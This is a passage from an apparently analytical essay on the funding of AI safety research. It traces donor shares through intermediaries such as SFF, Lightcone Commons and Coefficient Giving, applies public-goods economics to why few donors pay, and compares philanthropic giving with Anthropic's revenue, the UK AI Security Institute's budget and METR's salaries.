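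The formula also assumes that every grant from an intermediary contains its donors' money in the same proportions. This is reasonable for a pooled fund, but Lightcone Commons works differently. According to Habryka, donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets, up to the amount that they both want to give. Suppose one donor has a budget of $10 million and is willing to give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and is willing to give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the donor with the smaller budget pays the remaining $50,000 alone. That donor pays $83,333 in total, or 56% of the grant, despite having only a third of their combined budget.

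Tracing also can't show who caused a gift. SFF explains that since 2025 some of its recommendations have been matching pledges, in which a funder promises to match outside donations at a rate such as two to one. If outsiders give $100,000 and the funder adds $200,000, the funder's traced share is two thirds. But some of the outsiders may have given only because of the match, and the funder might have given nothing without their donations.

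### Tallinn's and Moskovitz's shares of two grant rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in its 2026 main round. According to Manifund, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million (54%) and Moskovitz $29.03 million (46%). The fund's application page had named only Tallinn as the funder, so applicants could not have known from it that nearly half the money would come from Moskovitz.

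These figures could still change. SFF has already cut the total by about $1.4 million since September 30, amid disputes over how it ran the round. It also expects to distribute $63.64 million, slightly more than it recommended. In the 2024 round, a similar gap came from Speculation Grants that exceeded the final recommendations, according to SFF (2024). If the same is true this time, we don't know which donor paid the extra $0.51 million, but Moskovitz's share would be between 45.6% and 46.4% in any case.

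The donors' shares of individual grants could differ much more. The round had three tracks with separate evaluators, and the largest, the Freedom Track, accounted for $31.22 million. If one donor favored that track, its recipients could depend on that donor far more than the average recipient in the round did.

Tallinn paid for all of SFF's 2024 and 2025 rounds, so a grant from either year is his money. Attributing every older SFF grant to him would overstate his share, because SFF's announcement for the second half of 2023 called him "the largest Funder", which implies that there were others. Manifund's description of the 2026 round as the first with more than one funder therefore seems to be wrong.

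The $21.29 million total in the same 2023 announcement includes $9.62 million in grants organized by Lightspeed Grants, a separate program that ran at the same time. SFF included these grants at Tallinn's request, and anyone who added Lightspeed's own total to SFF's would count them twice. SFF's two rounds that year add up to $42.29 million as announced, or $32.67 million without the Lightspeed grants, which matches the $33 million that SFF's homepage now shows for 2023.

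The first round of Lightcone Commons is harder to trace. When Habryka announced the platform in July 2026, the amounts on the tentative list of funders totaled about $24.3 million.

| Funder | Expected contribution, July 2026 ($ millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 10 | 41% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about 5 | 21% |
| Two anonymous donors | at least 5 | 21% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about 2 | 8% |
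| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about 2 | 8% |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller | about 0.3 | 1% |

Tallinn's contribution depended on other funders giving $10 million between them, and any funder could withdraw. By November 1 the expected total had grown to about $45 million, but the platform's website gave amounts only for the two pooled funds and no longer mentioned the anonymous donors, as Manifund noted. More than $20 million of that total was not on the July list. If everyone gave at least what they had planned in July, Tallinn's share of the $45 million is between 22% and 68%, and Moskovitz's is between 11% and 57%. The true shares could fall outside these ranges if a donor pulled out or if the pooled funds contained either man's money.

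A hypothetical nonprofit that received $1 million from Coefficient, $500,000 from SFF's 2026 round and $500,000 from Lightcone Commons would appear to have three funders, the largest supplying half its income. If Good Ventures paid for the Coefficient grant, and SFF's average split and the July shares for Lightcone Commons apply, about 67% of the money traces to Moskovitz and Tuna and about 24% to Tallinn. Two fortunes therefore supply roughly nine tenths of the nonprofit's money, though its list of funders may name none of the three people.

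Tracing changes the totals for the whole field much less. Coefficient's expected giving for 2026 is 54% of what Manifund expects all funders to give. Adding Moskovitz's $29 million through SFF and about $5 million through Lightcone Commons raises the share to just under 56%. Even that figure assumes that all of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Tallinn's contributions to the two rounds come to about $44 million, or 2.4% of the same total.

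### Epoch AI's published donors

Epoch AI is unusually open about its income. It lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with dates and amounts. The table adds up Epoch's entries from June 2022 to October 2026.

| Donor named by Epoch | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (nine grants) | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (two grants) | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
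| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio (two grants) | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **$50,056,707** | |

The concentration index is 0.91, equivalent to 1.1 donors. The latest grant, $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, is almost half of everything on the list, but Coefficient's share of the gifts before that month was already 93%.

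The October entry also seems to be only part of a larger commitment, because three payments of $22.7 million would total almost exactly the $68 million that Coefficient has promised Epoch over three years. Counting the whole commitment would raise Coefficient's share to nearly 98%.

Epoch's list names four donors whom tax records would not. Tallinn, Govindaiah and Shulman gave through donor-advised funds, and Aschenbrenner's gift came through Manifund. If Epoch had listed the legal donors instead, readers would see a few sponsoring charities and could not connect Tallinn's $600,000 with the money from SFF.

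Both SFF grants date from 2026. If they followed the main round's average split, about $349,000 of the money came from Tallinn and $297,000 from Moskovitz. This raises Tallinn's share of the listed gifts from 1.2%, the amount given in Tallinn's own name, to 1.9%. Moskovitz's part adds only 0.6 percentage points to Coefficient's 95.6%.

A much larger uncertainty is whose money Coefficient was distributing. If Good Ventures funded all nine grants, the share traced to Moskovitz and Tuna is about 96%. If a different Coefficient donor funded the October grant, the share drops to about 51%. Good Ventures probably funded most or all of the earlier grants, since Coefficient worked primarily with one philanthropic partner until recently, but Epoch AI names only Coefficient. Either way, Epoch depends on one adviser's recommendations for nearly all its listed gifts.

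Epoch does not itemize gifts below $70,000, and it names Schmidt Sciences as the funder of a mathematics project without giving the amount. Coefficient's share is probably still at least 90%, because the missing gifts would have to total more than $3.1 million to bring it lower. Unless the Schmidt grant was large, that would take at least 45 gifts of less than $70,000 each.

Fees for contract work could matter more. Epoch AI's clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the British government and the investment firm Bridgewater, but it does not publish what they paid. It also invests part of its funds, including in AI and semiconductor stocks. Epoch says only that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. If that means barely more than half, Coefficient's share of all Epoch's funding could be as low as about 48%. The 95.6% is therefore Coefficient's share of Epoch's itemized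 gifts, not of its budget.

### METR's unpriced list

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, appears to have a much broader group of donors. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organization TED. METR also names the following supporters:

- foundations and other grantmakers, including the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation and Astralis
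- the UK government's AI Security Institute
- pooled funds run by Longview and by the German organization Effektiv Spenden
- donors whom SFF advised
- individuals, including several from the trading firm Jane Street

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, though it uses free access to the companies' models. It earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

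Unlike Epoch, METR does not name Coefficient among its supporters. But METR says it has "many others", so the omission does not prove that Coefficient has never given. There may also be an older connection through the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. The center received $1.25 million from Good Ventures in the year to June 2023. The foundation's return gives the purpose as research related to AI alignment and does not show whether any of the money supported that team.

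METR gives no amounts, so we can't calculate any donor's share or the concentration index. It names 17 sources of donations, counting the people from Jane Street as one, but that number is little help in estimating concentration. The effective number of donors would be 17 if all gave equally and 1.2 if one gave 90% and the others split the rest, and what METR publishes is consistent with both.

We also cannot tell how many separate fortunes the names represent. The Audacious Project, Longview, Effektiv Spenden, Astralis and SFF all pass on other people's money, and the same person could give through two or more of them. Some of the SFF money is almost certainly Tallinn's, and some may be Moskovitz's if METR received a grant in 2026. The tracing formula cannot be applied without amounts and dates.

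Tax returns could show where some of METR's money comes from. METR's return should give its total contributions, and foundations such as Packard have to disclose their grants. Dividing each foundation's grants to METR by METR's total for the same years would give that foundation's minimum share. Gifts from individuals and the donors behind the pooled funds would remain unknown unless METR or the donors disclosed them.

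## What does the theory of public goods predict when a few donors are rich and committed?

The economics of public goods offers an explanation for why so few people pay for AI safety. If one member of a group values a shared benefit enough to buy it alone, the others have little reason to contribute, even if some of them are richer.

### Privileged groups

In 1965, the year before the NATO study, Olson worked out when one member would buy a public good for a whole group. Let C be the cost of the good, V its value to the whole group, and F the fraction of that value that goes to one member. That member gains FV, so buying the good alone is worthwhile if FV is greater than C, or

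F > C/V

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain enough from a public good to pay its whole cost alone. Suppose a safety technique costs $5 million and is worth $100 million to everyone it protects. A member who receives 10% of the benefit gains $10 million, and will pay the whole cost if nobody else does. If the largest share is only 1%, no member will pay alone. A few members might still buy the technique together, but Olson thought theory could not settle whether they would, since each might hold out for the others to pay. In a very large group, where nobody would notice one member's contribution, Olson expected that the good would not be provided without coercion or a separate reward for contributing.

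Humanity looks like the very large kind of group, because each of us is one of about eight billion people who would benefit from a lower risk of AI catastrophe. But F measures value rather than the number of people. Someone with $10 billion who would give up 1% of it to cut their own risk of death by one percentage point values that cut at $100 million, and concern for other people raises the figure. A single very rich and worried person could therefore make the world a privileged group for a project that costs tens of millions of dollars.

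A privileged group, like an alliance, still tends to provide too little of the good. Olson described the uneven division of costs as "exploitation" of the great by the small, but added that no moral conclusion follows from the word.

### How much each donor gives

Olson's condition is about whether one member will pay for a project of a given size. When several donors can each give any amount, economists use a model that Peter Warr analyzed in 1983 and that Bergstrom, Blume and Varian greatly generalized in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Each person has wealth w, gives g to the public good and keeps x for everything else. The total supply, G, is the sum of the gifts. People care about x and G, and each chooses how much to give, taking the others' gifts as fixed. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed that, under very weak assumptions, the model has exactly one equilibrium.

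A simple version gives each person the utility

U = x^(1−a) G^a

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the person puts on the public good. Giving one more unit lowers x by one and raises G by one. The proportional loss of utility is (1 − a)/x and the proportional gain is a/G, so a donor keeps giving until the two are equal:

(1 − a)/x = a/G, which means x = ((1 − a)/a)G

Since the gift is whatever the donor does not keep, g = w − ((1 − a)/a)G. A gift can't be negative, so a person gives only if

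w > ((1 − a)/a)G

The more safety there already is, the richer someone has to be before they add to it. For example, three people might have wealth of 100, 20 and 10 and a weight of 0.1 each, while a company has wealth of 1,000 and a weight of 0.005.

| Actor | Wealth | Weight (a) | Gift if nobody else gave | Wealth needed to give when G = 10 | Gift in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich donor | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
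| Second person | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 90 | 0 |
| Third person | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Company | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 | 1,990 | 0 |

The rich donor gives 10 and everyone else gives nothing. The three people care equally about safety, so wealth determines which of them gives. The company is ten times as rich as the donor, but it puts so much less weight on safety that it would have to be almost twice as rich as it is to give anything. The actor that gives is the one with the strongest commitment relative to its means, which in this case is not the richest.

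In *Identifying the free riders*, Andreoni and McGuire (1993) give a method for finding the contributors when people differ in wealth and tastes. For each person, they calculate how much the others would have to supply before that person stopped giving. With this utility function, the stopping point is aw/(1 − a), which is 11.1 for the donor, about 5.0 for the company, and 2.2 and 1.1 for the other two people. The person with the highest stopping point always gives. We then add people in descending order until the contributors so far supply at least as much as the next person's stopping point. The donor alone supplies 10, which is above the other three stopping points, so only the donor gives.

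The result is sensitive to the company's weight and wealth. If its weight doubled to 0.01, the company would give 0.9, but the donor would cut back from 10 to 9.2, so the total would barely rise. If the weight stayed at 0.005 and the company grew richer, it would start giving once its wealth passed 1,990. At about 2,220, it would give so much that the donor would stop. A company that puts little weight on safety can therefore end up paying for all of it if it becomes rich enough. A company has no single set of tastes, so its weight stands for whatever its managers and owners gain from a lower risk, including fewer lawsuits and a lower chance of dying.

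All three people could also do better than the equilibrium by agreeing to fund more safety. Without the company, the efficient amount for them is 13, or 10% of their combined wealth. If each gave 10%, the donor would still pay 10 and the others would pay 2 and 1. But both of the poorer people would then be worse off than when they paid nothing, because the three extra units of safety are worth only about 0.57 to the one paying 2 and 0.29 to the one paying 1. In any arrangement that all three would accept, the donor has to pay at least 12.1 of the 13, or 93%. An agreement can therefore increase safety here, but the burden would still be far from proportional to wealth.

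### Neutrality

If the only other donor has the same wealth as the rich donor, 100, and the same weight of 0.1, each gives 5.26, for a total of 10.53. The second fortune doubles the money available but raises spending on safety by only 5%, because each donor gives less when the other also gives.

Suppose we then take 4 from one donor and give it to the other. The poorer donor's gift falls to 1.26 and the richer one's rises to 9.26, so the total is still 10.53, and each donor still keeps 94.74. The neutrality result is that moving wealth among people who already give changes neither the total supply nor what anyone has left to spend. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove a version of it that holds as long as no giver loses more than their original gift. If we move 6 instead of 4, the poorer donor stops giving, and the richer one gives 10.6 alone. The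 total rises slightly because wealth has become less equal. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Guest editor's introduction*, list among the model's surprises that making incomes more equal can reduce private support for a public good.

Taxes have a similar effect. In the original example, if a government takes 3 from the rich donor and spends it on safety research, the donor gives 7 instead of 10 and the total stays the same. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, had found the same dollar-for-dollar response in gifts to the poor, which continues until private giving falls to zero. If the government instead takes the 3 from the company, which gave nothing, the donor cuts back to 7.3 and the total rises to 10.3, so nine tenths of the new money replaces the donor's.

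The effect grows with the number of potential donors. In the next table, every donor has a wealth of 100 and a weight of 0.1. The last column shows how rich someone with the same tastes must be to give anything.

| Number of donors | Gift from each | Total | Efficient total | Wealth needed to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 5.26 | 10.53 | 20 | 94.7 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 10.99 | 100 | 98.9 |
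| 100 | 0.11 | 11.10 | 1,000 | 99.9 |

As more donors join, the total rises but never passes 11.1, the point at which each of them would stop giving. The wealth above which a person gives also rises, toward that of the richest. Someone with wealth of 98 would join one or two donors but not ten. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that the share of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the economy grows. Only the richest give if everyone has the same tastes, and otherwise the contributors are the people with the highest stopping points.

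Under this theory, it is unsurprising that very few people pay for most AI safety work. But Andreoni concluded that the model has little, if any, predictive power, because it rules out giving by the millions of people of ordinary means who donate to charity. AI safety has small donors too, including the 2,000 people who Longview says give through one of its funds.

Neutrality has other consequences that are hard to believe. If a billionaire and a schoolteacher with the same tastes both give, they must end up with the same amount to spend on themselves, because each keeps ((1 − a)/a)G. As Faias and colleagues point out, contributors with the same tastes would not mind which of them received an extra dollar. We could explain both gifts by assuming that the schoolteacher cares thousands of times more about the cause, but if we can adjust tastes that freely, we can explain almost any pattern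 of gifts.

### Why the nonprofit seems to pay

So far, the donor has bought safety directly. In practice, the donor usually gives the money to a nonprofit, which changes how the contributions look. Suppose the rich donor gives 10 of their 100 units to a research group that has no other income and spends it all on safety. A comparison of organizations would show a group that devotes 100% of its income to safety and a company with a hundred times the group's resources that devotes nothing. If we count the donor instead of the group, the 100% becomes 10%, although the research and its cost are the same. Counting both would be a mistake, because it would count the same 10 units of safety spending twice.

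Economists who include a nonprofit in these models generally assume that it turns gifts into a public good and has no wealth of its own to contribute. Faias and colleagues describe one such model, in which a nonprofit uses donations to produce as much of the good as it can, and neutrality holds much as before. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Rational Nonprofit Entrepreneurship*, explain why someone who wants a public good would set up a nonprofit at all. By giving up the right to take profits out of the organization, the founder persuades others to give more than they would to an ordinary firm. On this account, a small nonprofit that spends everything on its mission is keeping the promise that attracted its donors.

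The example therefore supports part of the hidden-contributor hypothesis. But the donor still overcontributes, holding about 9% of the four actors' combined wealth and paying the whole bill, while the richest actor pays nothing. Counting the donor restores Olson and Zeckhauser's pattern only if we measure size by how much safety an actor would want to buy rather than by wealth. We know how much each actor in the example would want to buy because we chose the weights, but we don't know this for real donors, so a better test of the theory is how they respond when somebody else gives more.

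### Do donors cut back when others give?

In the basic model, a donor whose gift is small compared with their wealth cuts back by nearly a dollar for each dollar someone else gives. Studies of real charities find a much weaker response. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Economics of Charitable Giving*, government support displaces private gifts at most partially, because people get more satisfaction from giving a dollar themselves than from seeing a dollar of their taxes go to the same charity.

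Coefficient is sharply increasing its giving at the same time as the other funders, so recent AI safety funding does not look like displacement either. This does not settle whether the model is right, because donors may also have become richer or more worried, and either change would raise their gifts in the model. But one of Coefficient's reasons for giving more is to get organizations ready for other donors' money, which directly contradicts the model. The model treats all gifts as interchangeable, so it does not allow for an early gift that makes later ones more useful.

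The standard repair is to assume that people also value the act of giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, called this benefit a "warm glow" and mentioned social pressure, guilt and sympathy as other possible motives. We can add it to the example by giving each person's own gift a weight b:

U = x^(1−a−b) G^a g^b

If b is 0.01 and the other numbers stay the same, the rich donor gives 10.68, the second person 0.28 and the third 0.12. Everyone now gives something, because the first small gift adds a lot of warm glow, but the rich donor still pays 96% of the total. Warm glow can therefore explain why thousands of people make small gifts to AI safety without changing the prediction that a few people supply most of the money.

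It also makes displacement slightly incomplete in this case. If a government takes 3 from the rich donor and spends it on safety, the donor now cuts back by about 2.7. With a larger b, the donor would cut back less. Warm glow also breaks neutrality when donors value the act of giving to different degrees. Faias and colleagues report that moving income from one person to another then raises the total only if the recipient is the more altruistic of the two, in the sense of caring more about the result than about the act of giving.

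A good reputation could motivate a company in the same way that warm glow motivates a donor. A developer that publishes safety research may attract customers and staff whether or not the total amount of research matters to it, just as Portugal's army served Portugal's own purposes. We should therefore expect companies to pay for some safety work even where the basic model predicts they will contribute nothing, and to prefer the kinds of work that bring them credit.

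### Future people and other causes

Some donors value AI safety for the sake of people not yet born, which raises their weight a in the model. If this doubled the rich donor's weight to 0.2, the donor would give 20. The efficient amount would rise much more, because vastly more people could live in the future than are alive today, and none of them can pay.

Altruists can still free-ride on one another. If two donors both want future people to survive, each gets what they want when the other pays. Warr's analysis of gifts to the poor has the same structure, since the welfare of the poor is a public good for everyone who cares about it. *Giving With Impure Altruism* (Andreoni, 1989) treats charity and transfers between generations in a single framework for a similar reason. In the purely altruistic version, parents who expect their children to inherit a government's debts leave them larger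 bequests to compensate, much as donors offset one another's gifts.

It is less clear how much the weight a should rise with the number of people who benefit. Andreoni (2007) asks whether an altruist would prefer a local good worth a lot to a few people or a national good worth a little to many, if the total value were the same. If concern grew in proportion to the number of people, someone who expected trillions of future lives would have a weight close to 1 and give away nearly everything. Donors who give much less may care less about each additional person, or doubt that more money would reduce the risk much.

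A donor with this outlook may be closer to the basic model than an ordinary giver, because they care whether the catastrophe happens, not who prevents it. Their alternative to funding AI safety may also be another charity, such as malaria prevention, rather than spending on themselves. Faias and colleagues describe how the economists Cornes and Itaya extended neutrality to several public goods. Suppose one donor gives only to AI safety, another only to malaria prevention, and a third to both. If we move $1 million from the AI donor to the malaria donor, the AI donor gives $1 million less and the malaria donor $1 million more. The third donor then shifts $1 million from malaria to AI, and each cause receives as much as before. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, thought that such extensions counted against the model, and argued that economists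 should look again at why people give.

### Donors who bargain

The basic model also assumes that donors take one another's gifts as fixed, but large AI safety donors know each other and can make their gifts conditional, as Tallinn did with Lightcone Commons.

Donors can achieve much more by promising to match each other's gifts than by adding more donors. In the earlier example, two donors with 100 each give a total of 10.53. If each agrees to match the other's gifts dollar for dollar, a unit of safety costs each of them only half a unit of their own money, so they now want a total of 20, the efficient amount, and pay 10 each. Faias and colleagues trace the general result to the economist Hal Varian, and report a later finding that small matching grants make everyone better off when everyone already contributes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges follow the same logic,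 although they bind only one side. One advantage of having only a handful of donors is that they can cooperate in this way far more easily than millions could.

### Donors who want control

Donors may also care about which research their money supports. If two donors disagree about what is useful, neither will treat the other's gift as a full substitute for their own. Suppose each of the two donors with wealth of 100 thinks that the other's money does half as much good as their own. Each then gives 6.90 instead of 5.26, and total giving rises from 10.53 to 13.79. But each donor values that total at only 10.34, slightly less than when they agreed.

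A donor might also value influence over the research for its own sake. We can represent this with the same formula as warm glow, since influence also comes only from the donor's own gift. Such a donor will keep giving after others arrive, which makes funding more stable than the basic model implies. But satisfying this donor requires the nonprofit to do something it would not otherwise have done, whereas a letter of thanks can satisfy a donor who wants a warm glow.

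## Once donors are counted, do small organizations still contribute more than their share?

In the giving model, a nonprofit turns donors' money into safety research and adds nothing of its own. Real nonprofits may add something, because their staff can accept less pay than a company would offer. The donors may also be contributing more than their share, since far larger companies and states benefit from the lower risk too.

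### Counting each cost once

To avoid double counting, we can assign each cost to whoever gives something up to cover it. Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million in grants from donors, its staff forgo $2 million they could have earned elsewhere, and a company donates computing that costs it $1 million to provide. The work costs $13 million, of which the donors bear 77%, the staff 15% and the company 8%. If we listed both the donors' $10 million and the nonprofit's $10 million budget, we would count the grants twice and still miss the other $3 million.

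Intermediaries can add to the double counting. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, according to Manifund. Any Coefficient money in those grants could be counted three times, in Coefficient's total, BlueDot's total and the recipient's budget.

Investments can also be double-counted, though less obviously. Coefficient and Good Ventures also buy shares in for-profit AI safety companies, and by default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. If they pay $10 million for shares worth $10 million, counting both the purchase and the donation would credit them with $10 million for AI safety and another $10 million for malaria, although they gave up only $10 million.

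The hidden-contributor hypothesis is therefore right about grants. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger whether AI safety infrastructure like Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, and Berger replied that it clearly would not. As a funder's chief executive, Berger has an interest in saying so, but the size of Coefficient's grants to Redwood makes his answer believable.

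### Giving compared with the donors' wealth

Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away so far, according to Smith. If they also supply all of the $1 billion that Coefficient is expected to give to AI safety in 2026, their total is about $1.03 billion, including Moskovitz's shares of the SFF and Lightcone Commons rounds. Tallinn is giving about $44 million through the same two rounds.

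Estimates of private fortunes change with share prices and can miss assets that aren't publicly traded. The table therefore shows what fraction of their wealth the donors would be giving at three assumed levels of wealth.

| Donor and amount for 2026 | Smaller fortune | Medium fortune | Larger fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna, $1.03 billion | 10.3% of $10 billion | 5.2% of $20 billion | 2.6% of $40 billion |
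| Tallinn, $44 million | 8.8% of $500 million | 4.4% of $1 billion | 2.2% of $2 billion |

Even the lowest figure, 2.2%, is high. To match it, a household with $200,000 in savings would have to give $4,400 to AI safety in a year, and hardly any do. For Moskovitz and Tuna's 56% of the philanthropic total to be a proportional share, they would have to own 56% of the wealth of everyone who benefits, or more than half the world's wealth. By this measure, the donors contribute far more than their share, whatever their exact net worth.

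But a proportional share is not the only idea of a fair one. We could instead ask people to make equal sacrifices, and the answer then depends on how quickly money loses its value as people get richer. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the wealth, equal sacrifice means that everybody gives the same percentage. If it is worth only a quarter as much, the rich have to give far more. Under that assumption, a person with wealth w who gives away a fraction s loses an amount of well-being proportional to

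s / ((1 − s)w)

A household with $200,000 that gives $200 has s = 0.001. A donor with $20 billion is 100,000 times as rich, so s/(1 − s) must be 100,000 times as large for the sacrifice to match. That gives s = 0.99, which means the donor would have to give away 99% of the fortune. By this standard, Moskovitz and Tuna still contribute less than a fair share relative to small donors, though much more than billionaires who give nothing.

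The donors had also given away much of this money before they chose AI safety. They made the personal sacrifice when they gave it to Good Ventures, a charitable foundation that can't return it for private use. A grant to Redwood doesn't make the couple live less comfortably, but it leaves the foundation less money for malaria prevention or whatever else it would have funded.

### Giving compared with a developer's revenue

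Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day. The next table shows how long the company takes to bring in as much revenue as the donors give.

| Amount | Time for Anthropic to bring in as much |
|---|---|
| Forethought's full request for its budget to June 2027, $3.9 million | 30 minutes |
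| SFF's 2026 main round, $63.13 million | 8 hours |
| All the funders in Manifund's table in 2025, $566 million | 3 days |
| Coefficient's expected AI giving in 2026, $1 billion | 5½ days |
| All the funders in Manifund's table in 2026 (expected), $1.85 billion | 10 days |

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at this level for a year, it would come to $68 billion, and the company could cover the philanthropic total for 2026 with 2.7% of that.

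Revenue overstates what a company can spare, because most of it goes to the costs of earning it. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, though it has $131 billion on hand. Revenue is also hard to compare with a fortune, since a company earns revenue over time and a donor has a fortune all at once. The income from a fortune is more comparable. If Moskovitz and Tuna have $20 billion and earn 5% a year on it, their income is $1 billion, and their AI safety giving for 2026 would use up all of it.

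This yardstick doesn't measure how much Anthropic already spends on safety. In the only week for which the company has published a figure, in July 2026, safety used about 6% of its computing power for research and development. At that share, every $10 billion a year that Anthropic spends on such computing would include $600 million for safety, more than all the funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025. Anthropic would have to spend about $31 billion a year on research computing for the safety share to match those funders' expected total for 2026. That is possible, since its operating costs were running at about $70 billion a year in the third quarter.

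A frontier developer may therefore spend as much on safety as all these philanthropists together, even though safety is a small part of what it does. The company would do some of that work even if it didn't care about the public, because customers won't pay for a model that deletes their files. The public still benefits, but work done only to meet customer demand is an ordinary cost of business. Leaving it out reduces the company's contribution by an amount that nobody outside the company can estimate.

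### Giving compared with government budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models and studies how to control them. In June 2026 it reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. In October the government announced another £120 million for it, without saying how many years the money has to last (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute's existing budget is about $89 million a year at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts the £120 million to $161 million.

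Coefficient's AI giving was 4.6 times the institute's annual budget in 2025 and should be about 11 times that budget in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed nearly four times the budget. If the institute receives all the new money in one year, its budget will rise to about $250 million, a quarter of what Coefficient expects to give. If the money is spread over three years, the budget will be about $142 million a year, a seventh of what Coefficient expects to give.

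The gap narrows if we define safety more broadly. The same announcement included £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for cyber defenses and £70 million for a center that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. With AISI's £120 million, this comes to £415 million, or about $557 million. But Coefficient counts its biosecurity grants separately from its AI grants, so a fair comparison would have to include the biosecurity grants in Coefficient's total too.

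AISI also has priority access to computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. That figure covers a national program that other researchers also use, so we can't count it as part of the institute's annual budget. Other governments also fund AI safety. In the United States, for example, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each, according to Manifund. The British figures are therefore a minimum for government spending, but they come from a country that has tried to lead in this area.

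The UK has about 69 million people, so £66 million a year is roughly £1 per person. Suppose people would pay £2 million per death prevented, which is in the range governments use when deciding whether to improve a road. Spending £1 per person is then worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by one in two million. If AISI could lower the risk by one in 10,000, it would be worth up to £200 per person, or almost £14 billion in total. So either the government doubts that more money would reduce the risk by anything close to that much, or it is spending far less than its citizens' safety would justify.

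### What METR's staff give up

None of these comparisons includes the pay that nonprofit staff give up. METR is a good case for estimating that amount because it publishes salary ranges and hires people who might otherwise work for frontier developers.

In August 2026 METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offered $286,000 to $503,000 a year. Anthropic's advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* offered $350,000 to $500,000 in April. The midpoints are $394,500 and $425,000, so the gap is $30,500. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, and the estimate is therefore

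25 × $30,500 = $762,500 a year

That is about 8% of what METR would pay the same 25 people at the midpoint of its range, so judged by salaries alone, METR's staff give up very little. Using the bottom of both ranges raises the estimate to $1.6 million. Using the top makes it slightly negative, because METR's highest advertised salary is $3,000 above Anthropic's.

Salaries don't include company shares, which can make up a large part of pay at a frontier developer, so the table adds an assumed value of shares for each year a person works.

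| Assumed value of shares per person per year | Total forgone by 25 staff | Compared with METR's base pay for them |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.8 million | 8% |
| $200,000 | $5.8 million | 58% |
| $500,000 | $13.3 million | 134% |
| $1 million | $25.8 million | 261% |

The staff's estimated contribution ranges from trivial to more than twice what METR's donors pay them. Above about $364,000 in shares a year, the staff would be contributing more to their own work than the donors do.

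Several things could lower these figures. Not everyone at METR could get an offer from Anthropic, and if only half could, the totals would fall by half. Taxes would also have taken a large part of the extra pay, so the staff themselves lose less than the table suggests. For some of them, the realistic alternative is another nonprofit. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, offers $250,000 to $500,000 for its *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* role, and the midpoint of that range is below METR's. Someone who would refuse on principle to work for a frontier developer gives up nothing by choosing METR over Transluce, though we might say that they lose money by holding to that principle.

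Other considerations point in both directions. METR might pay its most experienced researchers well above the usual range, according to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, but a developer would also pay those people the most. Shares are also risky. Someone who turned down an offer a few years ago may have missed a fortune, but they knowingly gave up only what the shares seemed to be worth then.

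Staff probably sacrifice less salary than they used to. In May 2024 METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000, and the midpoint of its advertised range has since risen by almost a third, although the later advertisement is for a different job. When a nonprofit raises its pay to compete with companies, donors take on a cost that staff used to bear. The growth in funding may therefore be making the hidden-contributor hypothesis more accurate.

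METR is also unlikely to be typical, because few nonprofits can offer $500,000. The clearest sacrifices may come from people who work before anyone has agreed to pay them. Manifund reports that the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, had awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work by the end of September 2026. The winners had done that work without knowing whether they would receive a prize.

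Donors bear most of the cost across the field, even on a generous estimate of what staff give up. If nonprofit staff each gave up $394,500 a year, equal to METR's midpoint salary, it would take about 4,700 of them, or nearly 190 technical teams the size of METR's, to match the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026.

### Skill and results per dollar

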